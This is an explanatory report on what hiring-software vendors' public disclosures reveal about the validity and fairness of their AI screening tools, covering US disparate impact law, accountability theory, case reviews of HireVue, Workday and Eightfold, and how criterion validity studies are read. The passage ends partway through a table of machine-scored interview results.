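# What AI vendors' public disclosures can and cannot show about the quality of their systems, with hiring software as the main case

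## What do hiring-software vendors sell, and to whom do they answer?

Hiring software helps employers find, assess and choose job applicants. Much of it uses machine learning, in which a computer works out rules from past examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Vendors, the companies that build and sell the software, describe it in web pages, white papers, audit summaries and technical documentation. Such information is called disclosure, whether companies provide it voluntarily or because they are legally required to. Much AI policy is based on the hope that disclosure will keep vendors honest. Hiring is a useful case for examining that hope because the software affects who gets a job, and because US federal agencies have had guidelines since 1978 on how employers should show that a selection test is related to the job.

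### Four stages, and the software that does the sifting

*Help Wanted* (Rieke and Bogen, 2018), a report for the civil rights technology group Upturn, divides hiring into four stages, and later researchers have kept the division. In sourcing, the employer builds a pool of candidates through advertisements, job boards and direct approaches. In screening, it decides which of them to consider further. In interviewing, it assesses those candidates more closely, and in selection it makes its final choice and settles the pay. Vendors sell tools for all four stages. For sourcing, for example, the job board ZipRecruiter records which applicants an employer has marked with a thumbs-up and prompts similar people to apply. The stages can overlap, as when software screens applicants by scoring their recorded video interviews before any recruiter has watched them.

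Screening matters most here because it is the main filter between applying and meeting anyone. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), looked into automated recruitment in 2025. Its *Key findings* describe a company that gets around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate roles and asks everyone who meets the basic requirements to take a personality assessment. With so many applicants for each role, screening mostly means rejecting people. Rieke and Bogen made the same observation about the American market, where the tools often automate rejections but rarely automate the decision to hire.

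Some screening tools rank résumés. Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas explain the usual method in the Brookings Institution's *Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring*. The vendor collects current employees' résumés and some record of their job performance, such as sales figures. A machine learning program finds the words that successful employees tended to use, such as "product manager," and scores new résumés by those words. Nobody has to choose the words, so the program may also use patterns that nobody would have chosen. According to Rieke and Bogen, one résumé-screening company discovered that its model treated the name Jared and a history of high-school lacrosse as strong signs of success.

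Other tools make the applicant do something new. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the websites of 18 vendors of screening assessments. Eleven sold questionnaires, six sold games and six sold video analysis, with some overlap. The questionnaires include personality tests and situational judgement tests, which typically ask what the applicant would do in an awkward situation at work. Game-based tools infer traits such as decisiveness from how a person plays, and may use reaction times or memory to do so. In video analysis, the applicant records answers to set questions and software analyses the recording. The ICO found some employers scoring interview transcripts and others predicting personality types from the language, tone and content of speech. It saw no one using software to detect emotions in video.

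More recent tools use large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model can compare a résumé or a transcript with a job description and write out a score with reasons, without first being trained on the employer's past hires. AI can also conduct interviews. In a survey of nearly 1,400 full-time workers reported by the trade publication HR Dive, 34% of companies used AI for interviews, and half of those let it conduct the interview directly. Language models are harder to check in one respect. A model trained on past employees is meant to predict a stated outcome, such as sales, and an outsider can ask how well it does so, but a language model asked to rate "fit" may have no such outcome.

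SHRM, the American professional association for human resources, surveyed HR professionals in December 2025 and found that 27% of organisations used AI in recruiting. That figure includes résumé parsing, interview scheduling and job advertisements as well as the scoring of people, so the share of employers who let software judge applicants must be lower. SHRM also did not weight its sample to match the country's employers. But an applicant's chance of encountering one of these tools is probably higher than 27% suggests, because very large organisations receive a great many applications and are more likely to use AI in HR (60% of those with at least 5,000 staff use it for something).

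### Two questions about a score

Employers buy a score or a ranking, along with an assurance that it means something. That assurance raises two separate questions, whether the score predicts how well people will do the job and whether the tool passes people from different groups at different rates. Vendors tend to blur the two, since they can answer either with a word like "unbiased".

Whether a hiring test passes different groups at equal rates and whether it predicts job performance are separate questions. If an employer drew names from a hat, men and women would pass at the same rate in the long run, but the draw would not predict anyone's job performance. A typing test for typists may predict performance very well and still pass one group more often than another, if that group has had more chance to learn to type.

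Validity is the technical term for how well evidence supports reading a score as a sign of how someone will do the job. One kind of evidence is a correlation between applicants' scores and their later sales.

The second matter is arithmetic. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a job, and the tool passes 50 from A and 35 from B. The selection rate, the share of a group's applicants who pass, is 0.50 for A and 0.35 for B. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives the impact ratio:

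0.35 ÷ 0.50 = 0.70

US agencies interpret this number using the four-fifths rule, which comes from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures and is now in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024). If any race, sex or ethnic group has a selection rate below four-fifths (0.80) of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally treat the gap as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group, regardless of intent. At 0.70, the tool in the example breaches the rule. It would have complied if 40 people from group B had passed.

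The ratio also depends on the passing score the employer chooses. Suppose the employer lowers it, so that 90 people from A and 75 from B pass. The gap is still 15 people, but the ratio is now 75 ÷ 90, or 0.83, so the same tool with the same scores satisfies the rule. A vendor's claim that its product "meets the four-fifths rule" therefore applies only to the applicants and the passing score in its own test. An employer with different applicants or a higher passing score may get a different result.

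This calculation uses no information about the job, so anyone who has the pass counts and the applicants' groups can do it on the day of the screening. Evidence that scores predict performance usually takes longer to gather, because someone has to wait to see how the new employees perform. Even then, nobody can see how the rejected applicants would have performed.

### How the law connects the two

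Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids US employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer can violate it through disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of their group, or through disparate impact, which means using a practice that looks neutral but has an unequal effect the employer cannot justify. Disparate impact is the usual worry with software. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, addressed how the statute may apply to AI selection tools in its 2023 guidance, *Title VII and AI*.

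A disparate impact case has three steps:

1. The applicant shows a disparity. Someone from group B could point to the selection rates of 0.50 and 0.35.
2. The employer may answer with a business justification, by showing that the tool is related to the job and necessary for the business. This is where validity comes in.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative, another procedure that would serve the employer about as well with a smaller gap.

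Lacrosse illustrates the third step. People who played a team sport may be somewhat better at working in teams, so a résumé model that rewards the word "lacrosse" might pass the second step. But if the vendor can delete the word, rebuild the model and get predictions that are nearly as good with a narrower gap between groups, the employer will struggle to defend the original.

The order of the steps has an odd consequence. If a tool passes all groups at similar rates, the case ends at the first step and the employer never has to prove that the tool works. Many vendors, Raghavan and Barocas observe in the Brookings Institution brief, make sure that their assessments produce no disparate impact in the first place, and so avoid having to rely on validity. A tool that is useless but even-handed is fairly safe under this doctrine. (The federal position is itself shifting: the EEOC has sent a proposal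 to rescind the Uniform Guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.)

### Who can see what

The vendor, the employer, the applicant and the regulator all have a stake in whether a hiring tool works and treats people fairly, and each sees a different part of the tool.

The vendor is best placed to say whether a less discriminatory version of its model exists, because it knows how it built the model and from what data, and it can test alternatives. Outsiders can see very little of this, because vendors generally keep their models private, as Raghavan and colleagues point out, and keep the employee data behind them even more private. Even the vendor needs its customers' records to learn how the people its tool recommended fared at work.

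Employers have those records. They also have the scores and the list of whom they rejected, though they usually cannot inspect the model. Before buying, an employer would need to know whether the tool has predicted performance in jobs like those it is filling, and what the selection rates were among applicants like its own. After buying, the employer could check both itself, but few seem to do so. Many of the employers who spoke to the ICO had not fully assessed whether their processing was fair or whether the outcomes were biased, and 56% of the HR professionals in the SHRM survey said they do not formally measure the success of their AI investments.

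The applicant sees a web page and, later, a rejection. In the British cases, candidates could tell that a tool was in use, but the ICO found that employers often gave them only general information about it or referred them to another company's privacy policy. To judge whether the treatment was fair, applicants would need to know what the tool measured and whether that is relevant to the job. To bring a disparate impact claim, they would need pass rates for whole groups, which the employer and the vendor have but an applicant can't infer from a single rejection.

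The EEOC has a broad right to relevant evidence when it opens an investigation, but Rieke and Bogen note that it does not usually open one until an individual complains, and that it has few resources and a long backlog. Enforcement therefore tends to depend on complaints from the people who see least of how the software works. The agency's current plan, which runs to 2029, also shifts its attention away from disparate impact claims, according to the law firm AGG's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC's Rescission*.

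The *Introduction* to the ICO's findings reports that the regulator contacted 37 employers without waiting for complaints. Most of them thought it unlikely that they were making solely automated decisions about candidates, meaning decisions with no meaningful human involvement. After meetings, correspondence and some demonstrations of the software, the ICO concluded that 16 of them probably were. The employers had talked to it voluntarily and, in its view, in good faith, but they had misjudged their own systems. Any of those 16 might have sincerely made the same mistake in a public statement.

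The ICO had earlier audited vendors, with their consent. Most had considered the accuracy of their tools during development and periodically after launch. Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, reported that one vendor had never formally assessed accuracy and relied on its tool being "at least better than random", a description unlikely to appear on a product page.

### What it takes to hold someone to account

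In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch scholar of public administration Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, a person or body to whom the actor must explain and justify its conduct. The forum can question the actor and judge its answers, and the actor may face consequences. This narrower definition separates accountability from transparency, though policy documents often use the two terms interchangeably. Bovens had European Union institutions in mind, but the definition fits a company just as well.

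First, the actor informs the forum about what it has done. The forum can then question the actor and challenge the information or the conduct. Finally, the forum passes judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For Bovens, the possibility of consequences separates being held to account from the "non-committal provision of information". These consequences can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as a ruined reputation.

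A published document supplies at most the first stage. If a vendor posts a white paper stating that its game-based assessment is fair to all groups, a reader may learn something from it but cannot make the vendor say which groups it tested or at what passing score, and the vendor faces no consequences if the answer is embarrassing. Strictly, a voluntary white paper falls short even of the first stage, because Bovens requires that the actor be obliged to explain itself, and to a particular forum rather than the public at large. A disclosure law can create that obligation, but someone still has to ask the questions and impose the consequences.

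Of the other three parties, the employer comes closest to being a forum for the vendor. It can question the vendor before signing a contract, and it can choose another vendor. But its interests only partly overlap with the applicant's. A company with 10,000 applications wants to process them quickly and avoid lawsuits, and it may be content with a tool that helps it do both, even if the tool predicts very little. The applicant normally has no contract with the vendor and no standing to demand answers from it. In the United States, even the regulator's authority over vendors is uncertain. Title VII covers employers and employment agencies, but Rieke and Bogen thought it "not obvious" that the law covers technology vendors.

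Published documents could help hold vendors to account if a researcher spots a problem in them and a regulator or customer acts on it. Bovens counts journalists among the possible forums, and allows that the body that finds a fault need not be the one that punishes it. For example, an audit office exposes waste, and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. Bovens also calls openness a very important prerequisite of accountability. But the documents must be specific enough for a researcher to check. A researcher can't calculate anything from the sentence "our assessments are fair", but can calculate a ratio and take it to a regulator if a vendor reports that 35 of 100 applicants from one group passed, against 50 of 100 from another.

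## What do vendors say about their tools when no law requires it?

The fullest check of vendors' own documents dates from April 2019, when Raghavan and colleagues reviewed the websites of 18 companies selling screening assessments. They published the results in 2020 and warned that practices might have changed, so the study is best read as history, but nobody seems to have repeated it in the same way. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, still cites it, along with a British study from 2020, when describing what researchers know about vendors' claims.

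### From 322 companies to 18

The paper's sample started with the 300 best-funded companies in the recruiting category of Crunchbase, a database of start-ups. Two reports on hiring technology added another 22. Of these 322 companies, 39 had no English-language website, and most of the rest, such as job boards, did no assessment at the screening stage, which left 45. Of those, 22 either used no predictive technology or did not explicitly assess anyone, and another five gave too little information to classify.

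In that last cut, the study had to drop the vendors that disclosed least, so the remaining 18 probably make the market look more open than it was. Most of the 18 were also small, and 14 had 50 or fewer employees.

The authors then asked five questions about each company:

- Features: what does the tool take in, for example answers to questions, a recorded video or a game?
- Target: what outcome or quality does it predict, such as sales revenue, a review score or "grit"?
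- Training data: did the vendor build it from its own data or the client's?
- Validation: what does the vendor publish about how it checked the scores?
- Fairness: what does it promise about bias, and how does it keep the promise?

To answer these questions, the researchers followed every internal link on the vendors' websites, downloaded the white papers and watched the webinars. Almost every vendor offered a demonstration on request, but the researchers requested none because they wanted to record what was accessible to the public. They might well have learned more from a sales demo, though a job applicant is unlikely to get one.

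### What the 18 websites contained

The websites described features most clearly, because vendors need to describe a product such as a game to sell it. They were less clear about targets, the outcomes the models predict. Fifteen vendors tailored their assessments to the client. Eight of those built the model from data on the client's past and current employees, and usually let the client choose whether to predict performance reviews, sales, or how long people stayed. Such vendors can describe their procedure, but they have no single target to publish, and the finished model differs from one customer to the next.

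Thirteen of the 18 websites had no information about validation. ActiView and Plum.io claimed they had validated their assessments but gave no details, Koru gave some description of its validation, and pymetrics had a small case study. Only Good & Co. published several studies.

Even Good & Co. was open about only part of its product. It documented the psychometric part, which measures traits, fairly rigorously, and included a detailed audit of how scores differed between demographic groups. But it published nothing comparable about the algorithm that recommended candidates for "culture fit". Employers act on those recommendations, and a questionnaire can measure a trait very reliably even if the trait has nothing to do with who should join a particular team.

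Fifteen of the 18 vendors mentioned bias, though some did so only when discussing human recruiters, while 13 said nothing about validation. Seven discussed legal compliance or adverse impact in their own products, and three (HireVue, PredictiveHire and pymetrics) named the four-fifths rule. Of those three, HireVue and PredictiveHire said nothing about validation. One would expect this from the order of steps in a disparate impact case, where an employer has to show that a test is job-related only after the test is shown to have an adverse impact.

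Most of the claims about bias could not be checked as written. HireVue, for example, advertised "a highly valid, bias-mitigated assessment". To test "highly valid", a reader would need to know the job, the outcome, the number of employees and the strength of the correlation. To test "bias-mitigated", the reader would need the impact ratios before and after mitigation, at a stated passing score.

Koru wrote that in all its panels since 2015 the assessment "does not show bias against women or minority respondents". This claim is closer to testable, since it covers a specific set of people and a specific period. But for readers to test it, Koru would also have to publish how many people from each group took part, how they scored, and how big a gap it would have counted as bias. Group sizes matter because a panel with a dozen Black respondents could easily fail to reveal a large gap.

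Knockri said its AI was "unbiased because of its full spectrum database", which supposedly left the AI with no benchmark of an ideal candidate. It's hard to say what evidence would support or undermine this claim. A tool that scores people has to favour something, so Knockri would first have to say what its tool favours.

Even so, the study revealed a good deal about vendors' methods without access to any model. Several vendors described a similar routine in which they build a model, compare pass rates between groups, change the model if the gap is too large, and test again. HireVue and pymetrics specified that they removed or gave less weight to the inputs most strongly correlated with the protected characteristic. These descriptions imply that the vendors use data on race or sex while building a model, although the finished model takes no such data as input. Removing inputs may also discard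 information that helps to rank candidates within each group. Every concrete promise concerned equal outcomes, and none covered differential validity, where a score predicts performance better for one group than for another.

The researchers could not tell whether any particular model was biased, or whether vendors did more in private than they published. They also excluded news articles and conference videos to keep the comparison consistent. So the 13 blanks are evidence only about publication, and some of those vendors may have had decent validation studies that they did not release.

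### Three vendors under British law

The British study, *What does it mean to 'solve' the problem of discrimination in hiring* (2019), drew on a wider range of documents, including patents, recorded seminars and, in one case, source code. Sánchez-Monedero, Dencik and Edwards examined HireVue, pymetrics and Applied, a British company that helps people score applications anonymously but doesn't score them itself. They chose these companies because, unlike many competitors, all three had published enough to analyse.

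The patents turned out to be more informative than the marketing. In its patent, pymetrics reported tests on data from several customers. Some individual games produced different scores by age and gender, but the final suitability score showed no statistically significant difference by age, gender or race. HireVue's patent changes what the model tries to minimise during training. Normally that is one total error across everybody. HireVue proposed adding up a separate error for each group, plus a penalty:

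E = E_A + E_B + E_C + … + P

Here E_A is the prediction error for group A, scaled so that large groups don't count more than small ones. P is a fixed penalty if the results break the four-fifths rule and zero otherwise. The authors found no validation reports for this method and doubted that a formula with many such terms would produce a useful model. "Bias-mitigated" therefore referred to an actual procedure, but readers had to search patents to find it and still could not learn whether it worked.

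Both American vendors measured fairness by the four-fifths rule, which does not exist in British law. Under the Equality Act 2010, a tribunal may compare the proportions of two groups that a practice puts at a disadvantage, but whether the difference matters depends on the context, such as the size of the pool. The employer can then argue that the practice is a "proportionate" means of achieving a "legitimate" aim, a test that is very hard to turn into code. A British employer can therefore learn little about its legal position from a vendor's statement about the four-fifths rule, even if the statement is true. The paper also found no sign that the vendors tested for fairness by disability or social class.

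Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues thought data protection law might make vendors disclose more than equality law would. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) arguably gives candidates a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, without having to prove bias first. Vendors published far less than that at the time, and their claims and validation were "often vague and abstract, if they are provided at all". The researchers offered no view on whether the tools picked good employees, because they had no independent studies to draw on.

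### After 2019

A later and much larger survey, *Values in Emotion Artificial Intelligence Hiring Services*, covered "emotion AI", software marketed as able to infer people's feelings. In 2021, Roemmich, Rosenberg and colleagues searched Crunchbase for terms such as "emotion recognition", but the search missed vendors they already knew about, such as Retorio, which called its product "behavioral analytics AI". So they compiled a list of 3,195 vendors of human resources software, reviewed the websites by hand, and found 229 that claimed to infer candidates' emotions or something close to them. With wording that vague, a reader may not be able to tell even what features a product has.

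One of the 229, ZappyHire, promised to "Improve Your Hiring Accuracy by 72%". Despite the precise figure, the reader has to guess what the 72% is measured against and what "hiring accuracy" means. Roemmich and colleagues interpreted the language of such claims and did not count validation studies, so their work can't show whether the 13 blanks from 2019 have since been filled in.

The chief executive of pymetrics said in 2022 that a validation study was under review for publication, according to HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022). The vendor Harver now owns the pymetrics assessments. In the takeaways it placed before BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025), Harver calls its tools "fair and unbiased", which again addresses only fairness.

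### HireVue

HireVue now publishes far more than it did. In 2022 it released an "explainability statement", which HireVue (2024) called the first in the industry and a departure from the custom of "fiercely protecting intellectual property". HireVue wrote the current version, the *2025 Explainability Statement* (2025), partly to help customers meet their duties under the GDPR, so the document isn't purely voluntary. This somewhat supports the British authors' hunch about data protection law.

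HireVue says its interview software scores only the transcript of what a candidate says, and ignores face and tone of voice. In 2019 it also used audio and video. The software predicts the rating a trained human would give the answer, on a five-level scale, for one of 19 competencies such as adaptability. It was trained on 99,411 expert ratings, which HireVue breaks down by the applicants' gender, race, age, industry and region. HireVue lists the fairness tests that every model must pass, which are the four-fifths rule and several statistical tests, but it gives no impact ratios by group. HireVue's *AI Readiness Guide* adds that once a tool is in use, adverse impact analysis depends on the employer supplying demographic data.

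For validation, HireVue reports an average correlation of 0.69 between the software's scores and the human ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. This is good evidence that the software imitates the raters. The statement contains no correlation with later job performance, so it doesn't show whether the people whom the raters score highly go on to do the job well.

Oddly, HireVue had published such figures four years earlier. Leutner, Liff and colleagues (2021), in *HireVue's Assessment Science*, a company white paper, listed six results for interview assessments:

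| Job | What the score predicted | People in the initial sample | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Safety behaviour | 710 | 0.34 |
| Call centre sales | Sales performance | 404 | 0.25 |
| Retail sales associate | Staying one year | 696 | 0.29 |
| Technology sales representative | Sales performance | 380 | 0.42 |
| Flight attendant | Hiring outcomes | 53,194 | 0.49 |
| Tutor | Clients' ratings | 6,345 | 0.35 |

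The flight attendant assessment has the largest sample and the highest correlation, but its score predicted "hiring outcomes". If that means who got the job, a tool can do well by reproducing recruiters' mistakes. The other five correlations concern what people did at work, which is the kind of evidence HireVue's website lacked in 2019. Even these may not hold for other customers. For example, HireVue built the technology sales assessment to predict one customer's outcome, so the correlation of 0.42 may be different for another company's sales staff.

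The white paper also includes a worked example on fairness, in which mitigation raises women's impact ratio from 0.76 to 0.93 and lowers the correlation with human ratings from 0.58 to 0.55. HireVue gives the first ratio as 53% ÷ 80% = 0.76, but 53 ÷ 80 is 0.66. Both figures are below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. The discrepancy may be a typing error, and readers can catch it only because HireVue published the numbers.

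The company's current marketing provides less detail. HireVue's *Better hiring science means better hiring results* advertises more than 1,300 validation studies and reports that high-scoring candidates in graduate recruitment are over three times as likely to receive high performance ratings. The second claim does concern job performance, but the page names no study. "Three times as likely" could mean 15% against 5% or 90% against 30%, and the difference matters to a buyer. In its 2026 launch announcement for an AI interviewer, HireVue mentions "thousands of outcome studies", which is hard to reconcile with 1,300 unless the company is counting different things, and readers would need a list of the studies to check.

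HireVue's claims also vary with the audience. In the explainability statement, which it prepared with lawyers, the company writes of "minimizing the potential for bias", but on its help page *The science behind AI scored*, it says the software can provide "a non-biased recommendation".

### Workday and Eightfold

Workday and Eightfold AI sell software that matches candidates to jobs, and both have faced lawsuits over it, as DeRose (2026) reported for HR Brew. Workday denies that its tools make final hiring decisions or have a disparate impact.

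Workday's *Demystifying AI in Hiring* explains that the company's tools compare the qualifications in an application with those the employer has asked for. One tool, HiredScore Spotlight, grades how closely the two match, from A to D. The grade can be accurate even if the employer listed the wrong requirements, and the employer can't detect that mistake from the grade alone.

Workday writes in *Demystifying AI in Hiring* that its AI "does not consider or use protected characteristics". Workday's *Responsible AI at HiredScore* says the company uses gender and race data to balance the training set and to test the results, but never in the scoring. Both statements can be true if the first is only about scoring. Raghavan and colleagues found the same arrangement in 2019. Someone who read only the first statement would probably conclude, wrongly, that Workday doesn't use this data at all.

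The closest thing to validation in Workday's public principles is a requirement to document "utility evidence", which Workday's *Responsible AI Practices* defines as showing that a feature achieves its purpose and provides value to users. But the users of hiring software are mostly recruiters, and a tool that saves them time is useful to them even if its grades predict nothing.

Workday has also published a summary of a bias test it completed in March 2026. Workday's *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight* covers six months of grades for candidates measured against Workday's own job requirements. The data come from real hiring, but only for a software company's jobs and applicants.

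Eightfold AI makes the boldest claim of the three. It writes in *AI you can trust* that hiding candidates' identifying details and leaving decisions to humans "eliminate unconscious bias", so that every hiring outcome rests "purely on merit". One could test part of this by giving recruiters the same applications with and without those details and comparing whom they pick. But Eightfold can't vouch for every outcome, because by its own account other people make the decisions.

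In these claims, neither Workday nor Eightfold links match grades to later job performance. Both instead cite certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how companies manage their AI work. Eightfold presents such certificates as "verified proof of ethical AI", while Workday's *Trust by Design* more accurately describes the standard as one for management systems. A company can manage its AI work well and still sell a score that predicts very little about job performance.

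## What evidence would show that a hiring tool works?

HireVue's correlation of 0.42 with one customer's sales involves performance at work, unlike its more impressive-looking correlation of 0.69 with human ratings.

In the United States, two documents describe what counts as evidence, the Uniform Guidelines and the *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* (2018). The Principles come from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), the professional body for psychologists who study work. The American Psychological Association approved them as authoritative guidance, so they would still stand if the EEOC rescinded the Uniform Guidelines. Raghavan and colleagues point out that both documents treat validity as fundamental to a good assessment.

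### Three kinds of validity

The Code of Federal Regulations' *General standards for validity studies* (2008) accepts three kinds of study: criterion-related, content and construct.

Criterion validity is a statistical link between scores and a job outcome, which psychologists call the criterion. For example, a call centre might compare its salespeople's scores when they applied with their first-year sales.

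Content validity means that the test is a fair sample of the job, such as a coding exercise for a programmer. The employer supports this claim by comparing the test with the work, without waiting a year for performance data. The *Technical standards for content validity studies* call for "a representative sample of the content of the job". A realistic task isn't enough when software scores the answers. Calming an angry caller is certainly part of a customer service job, but the program that scores an applicant's response also has to reward what a good agent would do.

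Construct validity concerns a characteristic that nobody can observe directly, such as leadership or grit. The vendor has to show both that the test measures the characteristic and that it matters in the job. If a vendor sells a game as a measure of decisiveness, people who score high should also appear decisive on other measures, and decisive people should do the job better. The *Technical standards for construct validity studies* warn employers to expect an "extensive and arduous effort" over a series of studies, including criterion studies.

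Even measuring a candidate's competencies is hard. *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, by Liff, Mondragon and colleagues, describes software that scores interview answers for 15 competencies, such as adaptability and composure. The software's communication score correlated at 0.66 with human ratings of communication, but at 0.74, on average, with its own scores for the other competencies, and at 0.83 with its score for composure. Separate scores for communication and composure may therefore give an employer much the same information.

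### A criterion study, step by step

Four of the five authors of that paper work at HireVue, and they also ran criterion studies with five employers. One study concerned maintenance workers at a large manufacturer:

1. The researchers analysed the job to find out what it requires. They settled on following safety rules, which they measured with a single interview question.
2. They chose an outcome to predict, in this case supervisors' ratings of each worker's overall effectiveness on a three-point scale. This is crude, and a count of safety incidents would have been closer to what the question was about.
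3. They assembled a sample of 292 workers. A firm that hires ten people a year can't do this, and the *Technical standards for criterion-related validity studies* tell employers to work out first whether they have enough people for a meaningful study.
4. Applicants recorded their answers before they had the job, and supervisors rated them after three months in it. Ideally the supervisors never see the scores, because a supervisor who knows that someone scored badly may rate them accordingly.
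5. The researchers correlated the scores with the ratings and got 0.20.
6. They did all this on people whose data had played no part in building the software.

The last step matters especially for machine learning. HireVue's model for the safety question weighs 8,055 features of an answer, most of them individual words, and the company built it from 2,221 answers. With more features than people, a program can find a formula that fits its own data almost perfectly but fails on everyone else. Testing on fresh data reveals that failure. A vendor that builds a custom model from a client's employees therefore has to hold back some of their data for testing. It can also divide the data into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until every part has been used for testing.

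### What a correlation is worth

A correlation of 0.20 or 0.30 means little to most people, but one can translate it into job performance. Suppose an employer hires the 20% of applicants with the highest scores. If scores follow a bell curve, those applicants' average score is 1.40 standard deviations above the average for all applicants (a standard deviation is the usual measure of how spread out a set of numbers is). If performance also rises in a straight line with the score, then:

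average gain in performance = correlation × 1.40

With a correlation of 0.30, the gain over hiring at random is 0.42 standard deviations, so the average hire would perform better than about 66% of all applicants would have done. With a correlation of 0.10, the gain is 0.14 standard deviations, and the average hire would perform better than about 56% of applicants.

The multiplier depends on how selective the employer is. For an employer who takes the top half of applicants, it is 0.80, so a tool with a correlation of 0.30 yields a gain of 0.24. For the company in the ICO's findings that had 10,000 applications for 100 jobs, it would be about 2.67 if the company hired on the score alone. A tool with a correlation of 0.10 would then yield a gain of 0.27, so even a weak tool can be worth buying when applications are plentiful.

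If a tool's scores have a correlation of 0.30 with job performance, about 40% of applicants with below-average scores would have been above-average performers. At a correlation of 0.10, the share is about 47%, close to the 50% expected if scores were random.

All this assumes that the vendor knows the correlation, but small studies give imprecise estimates of it. With 50 employees and an observed correlation of 0.30, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.02 to 0.53, so the tool could be almost useless or better than nearly anything else on the market. With 500 employees and the same observed correlation, the interval is 0.22 to 0.38. For the 292 maintenance workers, the interval is about 0.09 to 0.31.

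### What the raw figure leaves out

An employer learns how well people perform only if it hires them, and if it hired them partly for their scores, their scores will all be fairly high. This narrower range of scores, called range restriction, lowers the correlation between scores and performance. Suppose a tool's scores would correlate with performance at 0.30 if everyone got the job. If the employer hires only from the top 20% of scorers, the correlation among those hired will be about 0.15.

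Performance ratings are unreliable. Two supervisors often disagree about the same worker, and this random error also lowers the correlation. Researchers correct for it by dividing the correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability, where 1 means no random error. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses a typical reliability of 0.60, which would raise the maintenance workers' correlation from 0.20 to 0.26. For managers it cites a reliability of 0.46, which would raise the same 0.20 to 0.29.

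These corrections are legitimate, but they let a vendor choose between a modest number and a flattering one. They also deal only with random error. If supervisors consistently favour smooth talkers and the software does too, that shared bias will inflate the correlation, and dividing by a square root will inflate it further.

Many studies avoid the wait for performance data by testing current employees and looking up their existing ratings. Psychologists call this a concurrent design. In a predictive design, applicants take the test before they start the job. About 80% of the studies behind the standard estimates are concurrent, according to Sackett and colleagues. But current employees have less reason than applicants to try hard or exaggerate, and they have all passed the employer's earlier filters. If everyone on the staff has a degree, their data can't show how people without one would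 have done. Correcting for range restriction doesn't solve this, because the correction assumes that the pattern among the people hired also holds among the people rejected. An employer can test that assumption only by scoring applicants, setting the scores aside for a while, and hiring some people the tool would have screened out.

### What the tool replaces

Even a tool with a low correlation may beat the method it replaces. For decades the usual yardstick was a 1998 summary by the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, which put general mental ability tests near the top. In 2022 Sackett and colleagues argued that such estimates were too high. Researchers had measured range restriction in predictive studies, where it can be severe, and then applied the same large correction to concurrent studies, where it is usually slight. The team's re-estimates include these:

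| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Low end in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Biographical questionnaire, scored by what predicted success before | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Conscientiousness test | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | -0.01 |
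| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | -0.07 |

In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers on a fixed scale. The low end is the value that the method should exceed in nine settings out of ten. It matters as much as the average because validity varies a great deal between employers. Structured interviews have the highest average, but a cautious employer might prefer the biographical questionnaire, which has a higher low end. Of the older methods, that questionnaire is also the most similar to the résumé models that vendors sell now.

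The new estimates are still disputed. Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, object to treating all concurrent studies alike. Employees' scores are typically about 90% as spread out as applicants' scores on personality tests, but closer to 70% on ability tests, so skipping the correction understates the value of ability tests more. They also cite older reviews in which predictive and concurrent studies gave about the same correlations. Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, object that the case for lower estimates needs data but rests on reasoning. In *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (2023), Sackett and colleagues answer a separate critique of the 2022 estimates by Oh, Le and Roth. They favour correcting whenever the necessary information exists, but say that published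 studies commonly leave out how the employer originally chose its staff. Several of the critics were still making their case in *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (2025).

Newer data support the lower figures, at least for ability tests. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship* (2023) combined 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and found an average correlation of 0.16, or 0.22 after corrections that critics can dispute.

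Among the methods in the table, ability tests also have the widest gap in average scores between Black and white test-takers, at 0.79 standard deviations, compared with 0.23 for structured interviews. If 20% of white applicants pass and scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, a gap of 0.79 produces an impact ratio of about 0.26. Even a gap of 0.23 produces a ratio of 0.71, which is below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. Employers used to accept the wider gap because they thought ability tests predicted performance much better. Sackett and colleagues calculate from the new figures that dropping the ability test from a combination of six methods lowers the combined validity only from 0.61 to 0.56.

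### Machine-scored interviews

Sackett and colleagues covered only established methods, and in 2023 they were still waiting for enough studies of games and automated interviews to make the same comparison. The best evidence on interviews so far comes from the paper by Liff and colleagues. It appeared in 2024, a year before the HireVue explainability statement that gave no correlation with job performance. The results with the five employers were:

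| Job | What the score predicted | People | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health insurance sales, call centre | Revenue relative to marketing cost | 228 | 0.27 |
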